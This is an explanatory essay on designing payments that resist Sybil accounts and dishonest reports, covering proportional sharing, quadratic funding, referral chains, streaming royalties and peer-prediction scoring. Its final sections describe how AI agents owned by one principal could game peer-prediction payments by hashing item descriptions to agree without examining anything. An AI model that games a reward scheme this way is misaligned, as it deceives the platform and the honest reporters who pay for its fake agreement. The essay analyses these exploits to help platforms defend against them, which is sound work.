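Setting up ten more independent businesses would take a human-run firm a lot of work. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna mention delegation to AI as one way to make the commitment. A principal could launch eleven agents, give each its own profit target and not interfere afterwards. The agents would be hard to recognise as Sybils from their behaviour, since they really would be competing with each other.

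## Which reward formulas give no advantage to splitting into many accounts?

Suppose a platform divides $1,000 a month equally among its accounts. It has 100 honest users with one account each, and one attacker who can open any number. As with the shared reward that Mazorra Roig and Della Penna studied, the attacker's profit from x accounts that cost c dollars each is

1,000x/(x + 100) − cx.

One more account raises the attacker's takings by about 100,000/(x + 100)² dollars. The attacker stops when this equals c, at

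x = √(100,000/c) − 100.

If an account costs $1, the square root is about 316, so the attacker opens 216 accounts and takes 216/316 of the pool, or 68%. If an account costs $0.01, the square root is about 3,162, so the attacker opens about 3,060 accounts and takes 97%. Each honest user receives $3.16 in the first case and $0.32 in the second, compared with $9.90 if the attacker had opened only one account.

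A second account would have to cost more than $9.71 to deter the attacker. A platform that cannot make accounts that expensive needs a formula under which extra accounts earn nothing.

### Splitting and merging

A platform can instead pay accounts for what they contribute, such as work done or money spent. A principal then gains by splitting one contribution among several accounts if the formula pays small accounts more per unit contributed, and separate people gain by merging their contributions into one account if it pays large accounts more.

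Suppose a rival contributes 100 through a single account. A principal also contributes 100, either through one account or through four accounts of 25 each.

| Pool shared in proportion to | Principal's share with one account | Principal's share with four accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of each contribution | 50% | 67% |
| Contribution | 50% | 50% |
| Square of each contribution | 50% | 20% |

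The square-root formula rewards splitting. Squaring the contributions instead penalizes splitting, but if one person contributes 100 and four others contribute 25 each, the four get only 20% of the reward between them, and they could raise this to 50% by sharing an account. A platform that used the squared formula would tend to end up with a few large accounts and no record of who was behind them.

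### Why proportional sharing passes both tests

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked which formulas avoid both problems. They studied Bitcoin, where "miners" contribute computing power and compete for a reward each time the network records a new block of transactions. They looked for rules that meet five conditions:

- Nobody receives a negative amount.
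- The rule pays out the whole reward.
- Payments depend on contributions and not on names.
- No miner gains by splitting into several accounts.
- No group gains by merging into one account and dividing the proceeds according to what each member contributed.

Only sharing in proportion to contributions meets all five. Suppose one miner contributes 4 units and six others contribute 1 unit each. If the large miner split into four equal accounts, there would be ten identical accounts, and each would have to receive a tenth of the reward. The large miner would therefore gain by splitting if it received less than four tenths, and four of ten equal miners would gain by merging if a miner of that size received more. So it must receive exactly four tenths, and the other six share the rest equally. The same argument then covers cases with two large miners, three, and so on.

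The result is limited, because other rules also give no advantage to splitting if the platform can keep part of the reward. For example, it could pay out a larger fraction of the pool as total contributions rise, and still divide that fraction proportionally.

The proof also assumes that miners care only about their average reward. Bitcoin gives each reward to a single winner, whose chance of winning is proportional to their computing power. Miners who dislike risk prefer a steady income, so they form pools and share their winnings. Chen and colleagues prove that when miners dislike risk, no rule that gives the whole reward to one winner can ignore miners' names and prevent both splitting and merging, unless it never pays anyone. The problem disappears if every miner receives their exact share each time. A platform should therefore divide each reward among contributors instead of raffling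 it, even if the raffle gives larger contributors better odds.

### The contribution must be costly to fake

A principal can fake many of the contributions that platforms measure, unlike the computing power that miners contribute. Michael Smith's streaming royalties were proportional to plays, so spreading his bots' plays over more songs did not raise the payment per play. The fraud was still profitable because each play cost him little.

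Suppose a marketplace shares $1,000 among users in proportion to their trading volume. Honest users trade $10,000, and each dollar of fake trade costs an attacker 2 cents in fees. The same calculation as before gives the attacker's best volume as √(1,000 × 10,000/0.02) − 10,000, or about $12,400. The attacker pays about $247 in fees and receives 55% of the pool, whether they use two accounts or two thousand. Without the attacker, honest users receive 10 cents per dollar traded, so fake trading is unprofitable only if the fee is at least 10 cents per dollar.

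Proportional sharing also favours the rich. Someone who contributes $10,000 receives a hundred times as much as someone who contributes $100, and any formula that narrows the gap gives the larger contributor a reason to split their contribution across many accounts.

*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates how much security blockchain organisations lose by narrowing the gap in votes between their members. When votes are proportional to tokens, an attacker has to match the honest voters' holdings dollar for dollar. Under quadratic voting, an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, so an attacker gets more votes by splitting tokens across many accounts. This cuts the average cost of an attack to $6,600 at ENS, a naming service, and $74,900 at Uniswap, an exchange, which are 1,472 and 4,039 times less than under proportional voting. At Uniswap, an attacker holding the same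 $74,900 in one wallet would have only 0.38% of the honest voters' power.

The discount is so large because only the cost of a wallet limits splitting. If a wallet costs c dollars to open, the attacker gets the most votes per dollar, 1/(2√c), by putting c dollars of tokens in each. At one cent per wallet, that is 5 votes per dollar, compared with 0.01 for an honest member who holds $10,000 in one wallet.

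### Prizes for progress

Some contests invite people and AI agents to improve a shared solution, and each accepted improvement becomes public so the next participant can build on it. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, applied the published prize rules of one such contest to part of its record, with 24 eligible participants and $20,000 in prizes. The rules combined prizes for the top three with a raffle for everyone who improved the score by at least 3%. One winner could have raised their prize from $6,000 to $9,600 by submitting the same work under two names and taking first and second place. Two others could have gained $3,286 between them by pooling their work under one name. Zanolini and Le do not claim that anyone did either.

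Zanolini and Le prefer a rule that pays for each step according to a price curve set in advance. At $100 a point, a participant who raises the score from 4 to 14 earns $1,000 in total, whether in one step or ten and under one name or several. Someone who copies the best solution and improves it by a hundredth of a point earns $1. Zanolini and Le prove that, among rules that depend only on a step's starting and ending scores, only rules of this kind resist both splitting and merging.

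The proof assumes exact scores. When scores vary from run to run, a useless change can succeed by luck. In one test, a single-run check accepted 8 of 20 attempts to submit a change that only renamed a variable.

### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding deliberately favours many small contributions. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed it for projects such as open-source software, which many people use but few pay for. A sponsor tops up private donations until the project has

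(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations. A single donation of $100 produces (√100)², or $100, so the sponsor adds nothing. A hundred donations of $1 produce (100 × √1)², or $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900.

If donors are selfish and act independently, this formula produces the best level of funding, because the subsidy makes up for the benefits to others that each donor ignores. But one person can turn $100 into $10,000 by donating $1 from each of 100 accounts. If that person owns the project, they get their $100 back plus $9,900 in subsidy, and at 50 cents per account, the accounts cost them $50.

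Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that has used quadratic funding since 2018, limits the sponsor's loss by fixing the subsidy pool for each round and scaling payments to fit. The attacker's gain then comes out of other projects' subsidies. The original proposal for quadratic funding recommends identity checks, audits and large penalties, but Gitcoin has also changed the formula.

*Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a post by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, proposes one variant. Without it, the sponsor pays 2√(ab) for each pair of donors who give a and b to the same project. The variant multiplies this amount by M/(M + T), where T measures how much the two have given to the same projects and M is a constant the platform chooses. The sponsor therefore never pays more than 2M in total for any pair, however much the two donate. *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019) describes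 a round that used a formula of this type.

This stops two rich conspirators from draining the pool, but it does much less against someone with many accounts, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. If M is $0.10, 100 accounts that give $1 each attract a subsidy of $900 instead of $9,900. If the attacker divides the same $100 among 1,000 accounts, the subsidy rises to almost $50,000.

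Commenters on the post also objected that the formula would penalise people who simply share an interest, such as climate change. Buterin replied that close-knit groups already have ways to cooperate and need the subsidy less.

### Counting groups instead of people

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes a later variant that rewards agreement between groups. At Gitcoin, each project's donors form a group. Someone who gives to several projects belongs to several groups, with a weight in each that reflects how they divided their donations. To calculate a project's subsidy, for each pair of groups, the formula adds up the weighted donations from people in the first group but not the second, then from people in the second but not the first. It multiplies the two totals and takes the square root.

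Accounts that support only one project earn it no subsidy, because the project's other donors are all in the same group as these accounts. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* reports a case where this would matter. In one round, 207 wallets, all created around the same time, gave similar amounts to a single project and nothing to any other.

A more careful attacker would also donate to other projects. Suppose they give $50 to their own project and a total of $50 to ten others, using ten accounts that each support a different one of the ten. Under the published formula, the attacker's project earns a subsidy of $225 before scaling. One account would earn nothing, so splitting still gives an advantage. But dividing the same money among a hundred accounts also earns $225, because donations within a group add up. The number of other projects limits the attack, and the attacker has to give away half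 the money.

Gitcoin had rejected an earlier version that grouped donors only if they supported exactly the same set of projects. Sybils could avoid being grouped by each making small donations to a different set.

Miller and colleagues report that 32 of Gitcoin's 38 rounds since late 2023 used the group formula, either alone or blended with ordinary quadratic funding. These rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight round managers they interviewed thought the group formula distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. One said it penalised donors who had independently chosen the same projects.

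This is good evidence that managers liked the formula, but only weakly supports the claim that it stopped fraud. One of the researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin, and Gitcoin also used other defences. Gitcoin's *[PASSED] GG20 Program Round Matching Results* describes the results as the platform's most Sybil-resistant so far, but credits both the formula and a second tool.

### Referral rewards

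Referral schemes can pay people for recruits they invented, even when the result being rewarded is real. In 2009, the US defence research agency DARPA challenged teams to find ten red balloons around the country. The winning team, from MIT, offered $2,000 for finding a balloon, $1,000 to whoever had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on.

*On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) points out that a finder could exploit this by inventing a recruit. If the invented recruit reports the balloon, the finder collects $2,000 under the false name and $1,000 as the recruiter. Inventing two recruits raises the total to $3,500. The person who really recruited the finder receives $500 instead of $1,000 if the finder invents one recruit, and $250 if the finder invents two.

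Their remedy sets a maximum chain length, H. Each recruiter in the chain receives the same bonus, b, and the finder of the balloon receives

prize + b × (H − h + 1),

where h is the actual length of the chain. Nobody receives anything if the chain is longer than H. Suppose the prize is $1,000, the bonus is $200 and the limit is five people. A finder at the end of a chain of three receives $1,600. If the finder adds a false name, the chain has four people, so the finder's reward falls to $1,400 and the false name earns $200. The total is still $1,600.

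Recruiters could also add false names between themselves and their recruits, but each false name uses up a place in the chain. If everyone recruits three others, the first person in a chain of five can have 120 people below them. Adding one false name doubles that person's bonus to $400 but leaves room for only 39 people. If everyone searching has the same chance of success, the false name lowers the recruiter's expected income once about 130 people outside that branch are also searching. With fewer outsiders, the recruiter may prefer to limit the search to fewer people.

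The remedy therefore needs enough starting participants. In the model, each person has at least three contacts, and the best version of the scheme works with 15 starting participants and pays at most three times the basic prize on average. Honest recruiting is the sensible strategy if people expect others to avoid strategies that can only hurt them. Babaioff and colleagues prove that, in networks of at least three levels, no scheme can make honest recruiting the best strategy regardless of what others do.

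The scheme also relies on false names being unable to find balloons. An ordinary referral bonus pays when somebody opens an account, which a Sybil can do. Zanolini and Le prove a related limit for contests that pay participants when others credit their work. If a platform cannot distinguish honest credit from credit that a principal gives to their own second account, it can pay no more for credit than lying costs. If it pays more, it must either reward fakes or penalise people for giving honest credit. The balloon remedy penalises the finder by $200 for each name in the chain, but cryptographic signatures stop the finder from leaving names out. A platform without such signatures could pay referrers a small share of the fees their recruits later pay, so that an invented recruit costs more than it earns.

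### One royalty pool or many

Smith exploited a common pool that streaming services divide among artists in proportion to plays. Under the alternative, user-centric payment, the service divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played.

Suppose a subscription costs $10, of which $7 goes to artists, and a fake subscriber costs a fraudster $12 in total. With user-centric payment, the fake subscriber brings in at most $7, however many songs it plays. With a common pool, if real subscribers average 500 songs a month, each play is worth 1.4 cents, so the fake subscriber covers its cost after 857 plays. Smith's bots each played more than 19,000 songs a month.

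*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (Yu, 2026) nevertheless defends the common pool. In Yu's model, faking plays is unprofitable for everyone if the service can remove fake accounts that play much more than real ones. In the paper's example, that limit is about 857 plays for an artist with hardly any real listeners. Even if the service can't enforce such a limit, the number of fake plays does not grow forever, because each one reduces the value of the rest.

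That ceiling can be very high, though. If fake accounts can each play 5,000 songs a month unnoticed, Yu's formula allows total plays to reach 12.6 times the real number, so up to 92% could be fake. A service could also combine the two systems, but in this case it could distribute at most about 8% of the money through the common pool without making fraud profitable. Limiting fake accounts to 1,000 plays a month would raise that maximum to 71%.

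Spotify announced a different change in late 2023. A track now has to reach 1,000 plays in a year before it earns royalties. Yu finds that a modest threshold like this either fails to deter fraud or leads cheats to fake more plays so that their tracks qualify. Smith's songs averaged roughly 1,200 plays a year, which would have met the threshold.

The choice between the systems also affects honest artists. With user-centric payment, an artist receives the full $7 from a subscriber who plays only one song all month, but 0.7 cents per play from someone who plays a thousand. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, favour this system because it reflects how many listeners an artist has as well as how much they listen. Yu cites other research finding that artists and platforms can both prefer the common pool.

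*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh et al., 2025) proposes a third formula, ScaledUserProp, which meets the paper's conditions for resisting fake subscribers, bribery and Sybils. It was also fairer than existing rules in experiments with real and synthetic listening data. The one remaining weakness of user-centric payment is that a fraudster with stolen accounts doesn't pay the subscription fees. Each account can still bring in at most $7, but all of it is profit apart from the cost of stealing the account.

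## How can a platform pay for honest reports it cannot check?

A platform can count plays, trades and fees, but it often has no correct answer to compare a review against. It may ask a buyer whether an agent's market research was any good, or pay people to label images as violent or harmless. Some of these questions are matters of taste, while others have a true answer that won't emerge for years or that only the product's owner knows, such as how often the product breaks down.

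A flat payment per review gives people no reason to lie, but also no reason to look at the item. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed one of the first payment rules meant to reward both effort and honesty. The paper's 2004 draft mentions the news site Slashdot, which gave users points for rating comments. Slashdot's staff noticed that some ratings arrived faster than anyone could have read the comments.

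### Why paying for agreement fails

A platform that cannot check reports can instead show two people the same item and pay them if their answers match. Von Ahn and Dabbish used this idea in a 2004 game where two strangers see the same picture and score when they type the same label. Lehmann's 2024 review of more than 25 payment schemes, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, explains why the game does not reward expertise. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

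The problem is worse for a platform that collects quality ratings, because reporters who are paid for agreeing can earn more by not examining the items. Suppose reporters who examine an item call it "good" 60% of the time, and two who examine the same item agree 80% of the time. If the platform pays each reporter $1 per match, honest reporters earn an average of 80 cents per item. If everyone says "good" every time without looking, they each earn $1 per item.

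Even when everyone else is honest, a person with an unusual experience may do better by lying. A buyer who gets poor service from a seller with an excellent record will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied, so reporting "good" is safer.

Peer prediction tries to fix this. It still pays reporters based on how their reports relate to other people's, but agreement alone does not earn payment.

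### Scoring how well one report predicts another

In the 2004 draft's example, half of all products are high quality and half are low quality. A buyer has a good experience with 85% of the high-quality products and 45% of the low-quality ones. A buyer who has had a bad experience should therefore think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. After a good experience, that estimate should be 71%.

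Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser have the platform make this calculation for the reporter. It treats a report of "bad" as a forecast that the next reporter will say "good" with a probability of 54%, and a report of "good" as a forecast of 71%. It then scores the forecast against what the next reporter says, using a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster's true belief. One such formula is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. After a bad experience, the average scores are:

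- "bad" (honest): 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- "good" (a lie): 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

An honest report scores better, even though "good" is still more likely to match. The platform can add a constant to make all payments positive and scale them up to cover the effort of a careful review, without changing which report pays best.

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone, but it isn't the only one. If everyone always says "good", each report scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is better than the −0.63 that honest reporters average. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser acknowledged that reporters might collude, and suggested choosing the comparison report at random after all the reports are in. This makes it harder to collude with a particular reporter, but "always say good" works with any partner. They also showed how reporters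 could fund each other's payments so that they cannot all profit from colluding, although colluders would still avoid the effort of examining what they rate.

The method also works only if the platform knows the percentages in the example and the reporters believe them. A site with a long history of ratings could estimate these percentages, but a new marketplace could not.

### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

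Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the platform to know these percentages. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of respondents say "bad" when the average prediction was 20%. "Bad" is the minority answer, but it was more common than predicted, so everyone who gave it scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, while those who said "good" score ln(70/80), or −0.13.

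This encourages honesty because having an experience is evidence that others have had it too. In the earlier example, a buyer with a bad experience expects 46% of the others to report one, but should expect their predictions to average only about 37%, since many of them had a good experience and predict 29%. So that buyer should think "bad" is likely to be more common than predicted. A buyer with a good experience can reason the same way about "good".

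The scheme assumes that respondents started with the same beliefs. Lehmann notes that no study using the scheme has reported checking this assumption, and that data from similar surveys show people often start with very different beliefs. Prelec's original version also needs a large crowd, because shares calculated from a few answers are unreliable. Witkowski and Parkes later found a version for yes-or-no questions that works with three people.

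### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Platforms usually ask the same people about many items, and Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the extra items to detect empty agreement. Suppose Ann and Ben both review item 1, Ann also reviews item 2, and Ben also reviews item 3. Ann's payment has two parts:

1. Ann receives $1 if the two reports on item 1 match.
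2. Ann loses $1 if Ann's report on item 2 matches Ben's report on item 3.

A match between reports on different items says nothing about either item. It only reflects how often Ann and Ben each say "good".

With the figures from before, honest reporters match on the same item 80% of the time. On different items, both say "good" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both say "bad" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they match 52% of the time. Honest reporters therefore earn 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28 per item.

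| Behaviour | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Ann's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.80 | 0.52 | $0.28 |
| Both always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | $0 |
| Both say "good" at random, 60% of the time | 0.52 | 0.52 | $0 |
| Ann always says "good", Ben is honest | 0.60 | 0.60 | $0 |
| Ann reverses every answer, Ben is honest | 0.20 | 0.48 | −$0.28 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays any reporter more. This holds even if some reporters are better judges than others and the platform doesn't know how good each one is.

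The payments may have to be large. If examining an item costs a reporter 35 cents of effort, the platform must raise the prize from $1 to more than $1.25. The prize must be larger still when nearly all items are good, because honest reports then usually match even when they are about different items. If 95% of items are good and reporters never make mistakes, an honest reporter earns an average of 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²), or 9.5 cents, per dollar of prize, so the prize has to exceed $3.68. A platform could avoid negative payments by adding $1 to each one, but reporters who always say "good" would also get the dollar.

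### More than two answers

Exact matching works less well for star ratings. If Ann gives an item four stars and Ben gives it five, they broadly agree, but the rule above treats this like a one and a five. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) solves this with a method called correlated agreement, which counts two answers as matching if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose Ann gives four stars to 30% of items and Ben gives five stars to 40%. By chance, this combination would occur 12% of the time. If it occurs on 18% of the items they share, the platform treats it as a match. The rest of the payment rule stays the same.

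This guarantees that no strategy earns a reporter more than honesty, and that reporting without looking earns strictly less. Other strategies may earn the same as honesty, though. For example, if four-star and five-star ratings are correlated strongly enough, a reporter could report every four as a five without earning less, and the platform would lose the distinction between them.

The platform has to know which answers are positively correlated, but not how strongly. It can estimate this from the reports if there are many items, but then the guarantee is only approximate. The added complication seems necessary in practice. Shnayder and colleagues found that students' grades for each other's work on a large online course platform did not meet the condition under which exact matching is enough.

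All of this assumes that the items are alike before anyone examines them. But a site that asks whether a restaurant is noisy and whether it has parking would expect different answers to the two questions. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) extends correlated agreement to such cases, and the extension performed well in simulations based on user reports from a popular maps service.

### Kong's determinant

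Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a payment that requires no knowledge of how answers are related. For questions with two answers, Ann and Ben review at least four of the same items. The platform splits these items into two groups and calculates the following for each:

(both say "good" × both say "bad") − (only Ann says "good" × only Ben says "good").

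This number is the determinant of the table of counts. In the version used in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Ann's payment is the product of the two determinants.

Suppose each group has ten items and the counts match the averages above. Ann and Ben both say "good" on five items and both say "bad" on three. Only Ann says "good" on one of the other two, and only Ben does on the last. Each group's determinant is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14, so Ann receives 14 × 14 = 196 points. If Ann always says "good", both products in the determinant are zero, so she receives nothing. If she says "good" about half of the items that looked bad, the average counts give a determinant of 5.5 × 1.5 − 2.5 × 0.5 = 7, and she receives 49 points.

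Ann's misreporting halved the determinant, and would have done so whatever Ben's habits were. Misreporting always multiplies the determinant by a factor that depends only on the reporter's own behaviour and is never larger than 1 in size. So honesty is Ann's best choice whatever Ben does, as long as his reports contain some information. Under the earlier schemes, honesty is guaranteed to be the best choice only if other people are honest. However, swapping every "good" and "bad" earns Ann exactly as much as honesty, because it flips the sign of both determinants and leaves their product unchanged.

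The method needs at least twice as many items as there are possible answers, so a five-star scale requires at least ten. Kong notes that earlier schemes needed an unlimited number of items to offer this guarantee exactly. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) later showed that the determinant payment belongs to a family of payments with the same property.

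Kong assumes that the items are alike and that each reporter behaves the same way on all of them. The guarantee also covers people who already have an opinion, such as diners who have eaten at the restaurant. If forming an opinion takes work, no payment based only on other people's reports can make someone do that work when nobody else does.

### What people did when researchers tried it

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on whether people settle on honesty, with about 2,000 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In most versions, groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, the players visited a house that gave out either mostly M&M's or mostly gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid them according to how their claims compared, under rules that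 made honesty an equilibrium. Players could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims.

Under the first set of payments, honest players could expect 91 cents on average, while players in a group that always claimed M&M's got $1.50 each. The share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% ended with everyone honest. The researchers then set equal payments for the two kinds of sweet, hoping to make it harder for players to settle on one. But 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

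Two further versions were designed to prevent this. One made it profitable to break away when everybody made the same claim. The other paid 15 cents for unanimity, compared with an average of 50 cents for honesty. Players mostly stopped making unanimous claims, but no game in either version settled on honesty. In the 15-cent version, players averaged 57 cents, more than if they had all been honest.

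In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat 90 cents. Two thirds of them were honest in every round.

This is strong evidence that an honest equilibrium does not guarantee honest reports, and that payments can make reporters less honest. But the workers only had to repeat what they had been given, so those on the flat payment would have saved no effort by misreporting. They also played many rounds with the same partners, which helped them learn to coordinate. The experiment tested payments for single questions, so it does not show how people would respond to Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Shnayder and colleagues cite a study by Faltings and others in which empty agreement did not seem to be a problem, perhaps because there were many possible answers.

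An experiment by Baillon and others, reviewed by Lehmann, tested how payment affects effort. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the real one, and could do an extra unpaid task to draw a marble from the real box as a clue. Some received a flat fee, while others made bets that depended either on other people's answers or on the real box. The researchers explained the payments in full. People who bet on others' answers did significantly more of the extra tasks than those on a flat fee, but fewer than those who bet on the truth.

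In most experiments said to test Prelec's truth serum, researchers tell participants that honesty will maximise their pay but don't explain how the scoring works, so the results may only show that participants believed them. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method", and it can be effective. Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would give to charity. People said 77% when the question was hypothetical but gave 44% when the money was real. Those who answered the hypothetical question after being told that the scoring rewarded honesty said 47%. In another of their experiments, participants weren't told this and saw only their scores, yet they gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names. This is weak evidence that people can learn honesty from the scores alone.

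In a trial in a real class where students graded each other's work, a scheme that, like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, uses several questions produced a small but significant improvement. Lehmann judged the overall evidence too thin to recommend any of these mechanisms for science, policy or business.

### The case for spot checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) raise a more basic objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Reporters can often base their reports on something they see without examining the item, such as its title or length. Suppose everyone says "good" when the title has an even number of letters, which is true of half the items, and "bad" otherwise. They agree every time on the same item and half the time on different ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule then pays 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, compared with 0.28 for honest work. Kong's determinant rises from 14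 to 25, so the payment rises from 196 points to 625.

Dishonest reports can vary from item to item and agree closely, just as reports from excellent reviewers would. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no payment based only on reports can rule out such dishonest reporting unless the platform knows in advance what honest reports should look like.

One remedy is the spot check, in which a trusted evaluator examines a random sample of items. The platform pays reporters on those items according to how well they agree with the evaluator, and pays a flat amount on all other items. This makes honesty each reporter's best choice, whatever the others do.

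Suppose an honest review takes effort worth 7 cents. On checked items, the platform uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with the trusted evaluator replacing Ben. If the evaluator agrees with honest reporters as often as they agree with each other, then on average an honest report earns 28 cents and a report based on the title earns nothing. Honest work is therefore worthwhile if the platform checks more than 7/28, or 25%, of items.

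The platform needs more checks if it also uses peer prediction on the unchecked items. Honest reporters would earn 28 cents on every item, or 21 cents after subtracting 7 cents for effort. Reporters who all based their reports on the title would earn 50 cents on each unchecked item, so they would do better than honest ones unless the platform checked at least 58% of items. Even then, a single reporter who switched to honest work would lose the 50 cents for agreeing with the others, so the platform would have to check more than 73% to make switching worthwhile. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that flat pay needs no more checks than any peer-prediction scheme they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the reporters.

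They hold the size of the payments fixed because they have student grades in mind. A platform that pays money can check less often and pay more for each checked item. In the example, checking 2.5% of items would be enough if payments on checked items were ten times as large. The average payment for honest work would stay the same, but a reporter's income would be much less steady.

Spot checks also have some practical support. The researchers used them in a peer-grading system for a large class over three years and report that the system worked well.

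### Replies from the designers of peer prediction

Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks because checking enough reports to motivate people would be too wasteful. Kong adds that checks are impossible when the answer is subjective or nobody can find out the truth. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that people who coordinate on an unintended cue may do better than honest reporters, which they call a limitation of the model. They think it is important to learn how far a system can go without the truth, though they don't claim that the truth is never available.

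Kong's point is hard to answer when reports are purely about taste. An expert can assess a restaurant's food, but cannot check whether a particular customer enjoyed it. A marketplace for agents mostly needs judgements that somebody can usually check for a price, such as whether a program runs or a translation is accurate. The objection about waste depends on that price and on how much the platform can pay or withhold after each check. Spot checks look like the safer choice for checkable work.

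Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that if each item has any chance, however small, of going to a trusted reporter, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium under their rule. This is consistent with the 58% and 73% above because reporters in their model have no title to look at, so those who skip the work can't coordinate their reports on anything that varies from item to item.

A few trusted evaluators can also support honest reporting in a much larger group. In a scheme by de Alfaro and others, trusted evaluators check only the top layer of reporters, and the platform scores each lower layer against the one above it. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the checks at the top are strong enough and reporters know which layer they are in.

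Karger and others tested something similar with 1,284 people who made forecasts. Some earned more for coming close to the predictions of a separate group of experts, who were themselves paid for accuracy. Lehmann reports that the people paid this way were significantly more accurate than those on flat pay, and about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes. The participants may have treated the experts' predictions as a stand-in for the truth, so the result supports comparing reports with a trusted source more than it supports peer prediction among equals.

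### Separate reporters who do not coordinate

Peer prediction without checks depends most on two assumptions. One is that reporters are separate people who each form their own view. A principal with many accounts could examine each item once and submit the same report from all of them. When the platform compared two of these accounts, they would always agree and earn 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.28 for two honest strangers.

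The other assumption is that reporters do not coordinate item by item. Dasgupta and Ghosh justify this by keeping reporters from learning whom the platform compares them with. That prevents private deals, but reporters who have never communicated can still use the title rule if they all think of it. Copies of the same AI model could arrive at the same rule independently, which people might struggle to do.

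## Do those payments still work when the reporters are AI agents?

A principal with two accounts can exploit Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment without examining any items. The payment rewards two reporters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts the rate at which they agree on different items. For each item, the principal has both accounts base their answer on the same coin flip. An agent can produce the flip from the item's description, for instance by hashing it (converting the text into an effectively random number) and saying "good" if the result is even.

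The two accounts then agree on every item they share and on half of all pairs of different items, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per item, compared with 0.28 for two honest strangers in the previous section's example.

A principal who compares the two accounts' assignments can earn even more. Both accounts say "good" about the items they share. On the other items, one always says "good" and the other always says "bad", so their answers there never match, and they earn the full $1. A platform can prevent this by making both comparisons on shared items. With two possible answers and many items, the principal can then earn at most about $0.50, the same as with the coin flip.

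### Why one owner is worse than a conspiracy

Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, looked for payments that still work when reporters collude. One of their designs collects four reports on the same product. It pays reporters who belong to a majority of three and pays almost nothing when all four agree, so it is unprofitable for everyone to say "good" every time. The group could agree that three will say "good" and one "bad", but the one saying "bad" would earn nothing and so have no reason to cooperate.

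A principal who owns all four accounts doesn't care which of them gets the money. The principal can have three accounts report "good" and the fourth "bad", then collect three payments. Jurca and Faltings point out that accounts with one owner can share their gains without paying each other. They consider collusion impossible to prevent when one principal controls every account. They also prove that once more than half of the reporters collude, no payment based on reports can make honesty each colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders do.

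Some of these designs work because strangers find it hard to coordinate on untruthful answers or to pay each other small sums. Agents with the same principal can do both easily. The principal could also buy a majority. At 50 cents per account, it could outnumber 100 honest reporters with 101 accounts for $50.50.

### Separate owners, same model

Agents that belong to different people may answer alike if they run on the same model, or even on different ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

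Newer models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models tend to be more alike. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

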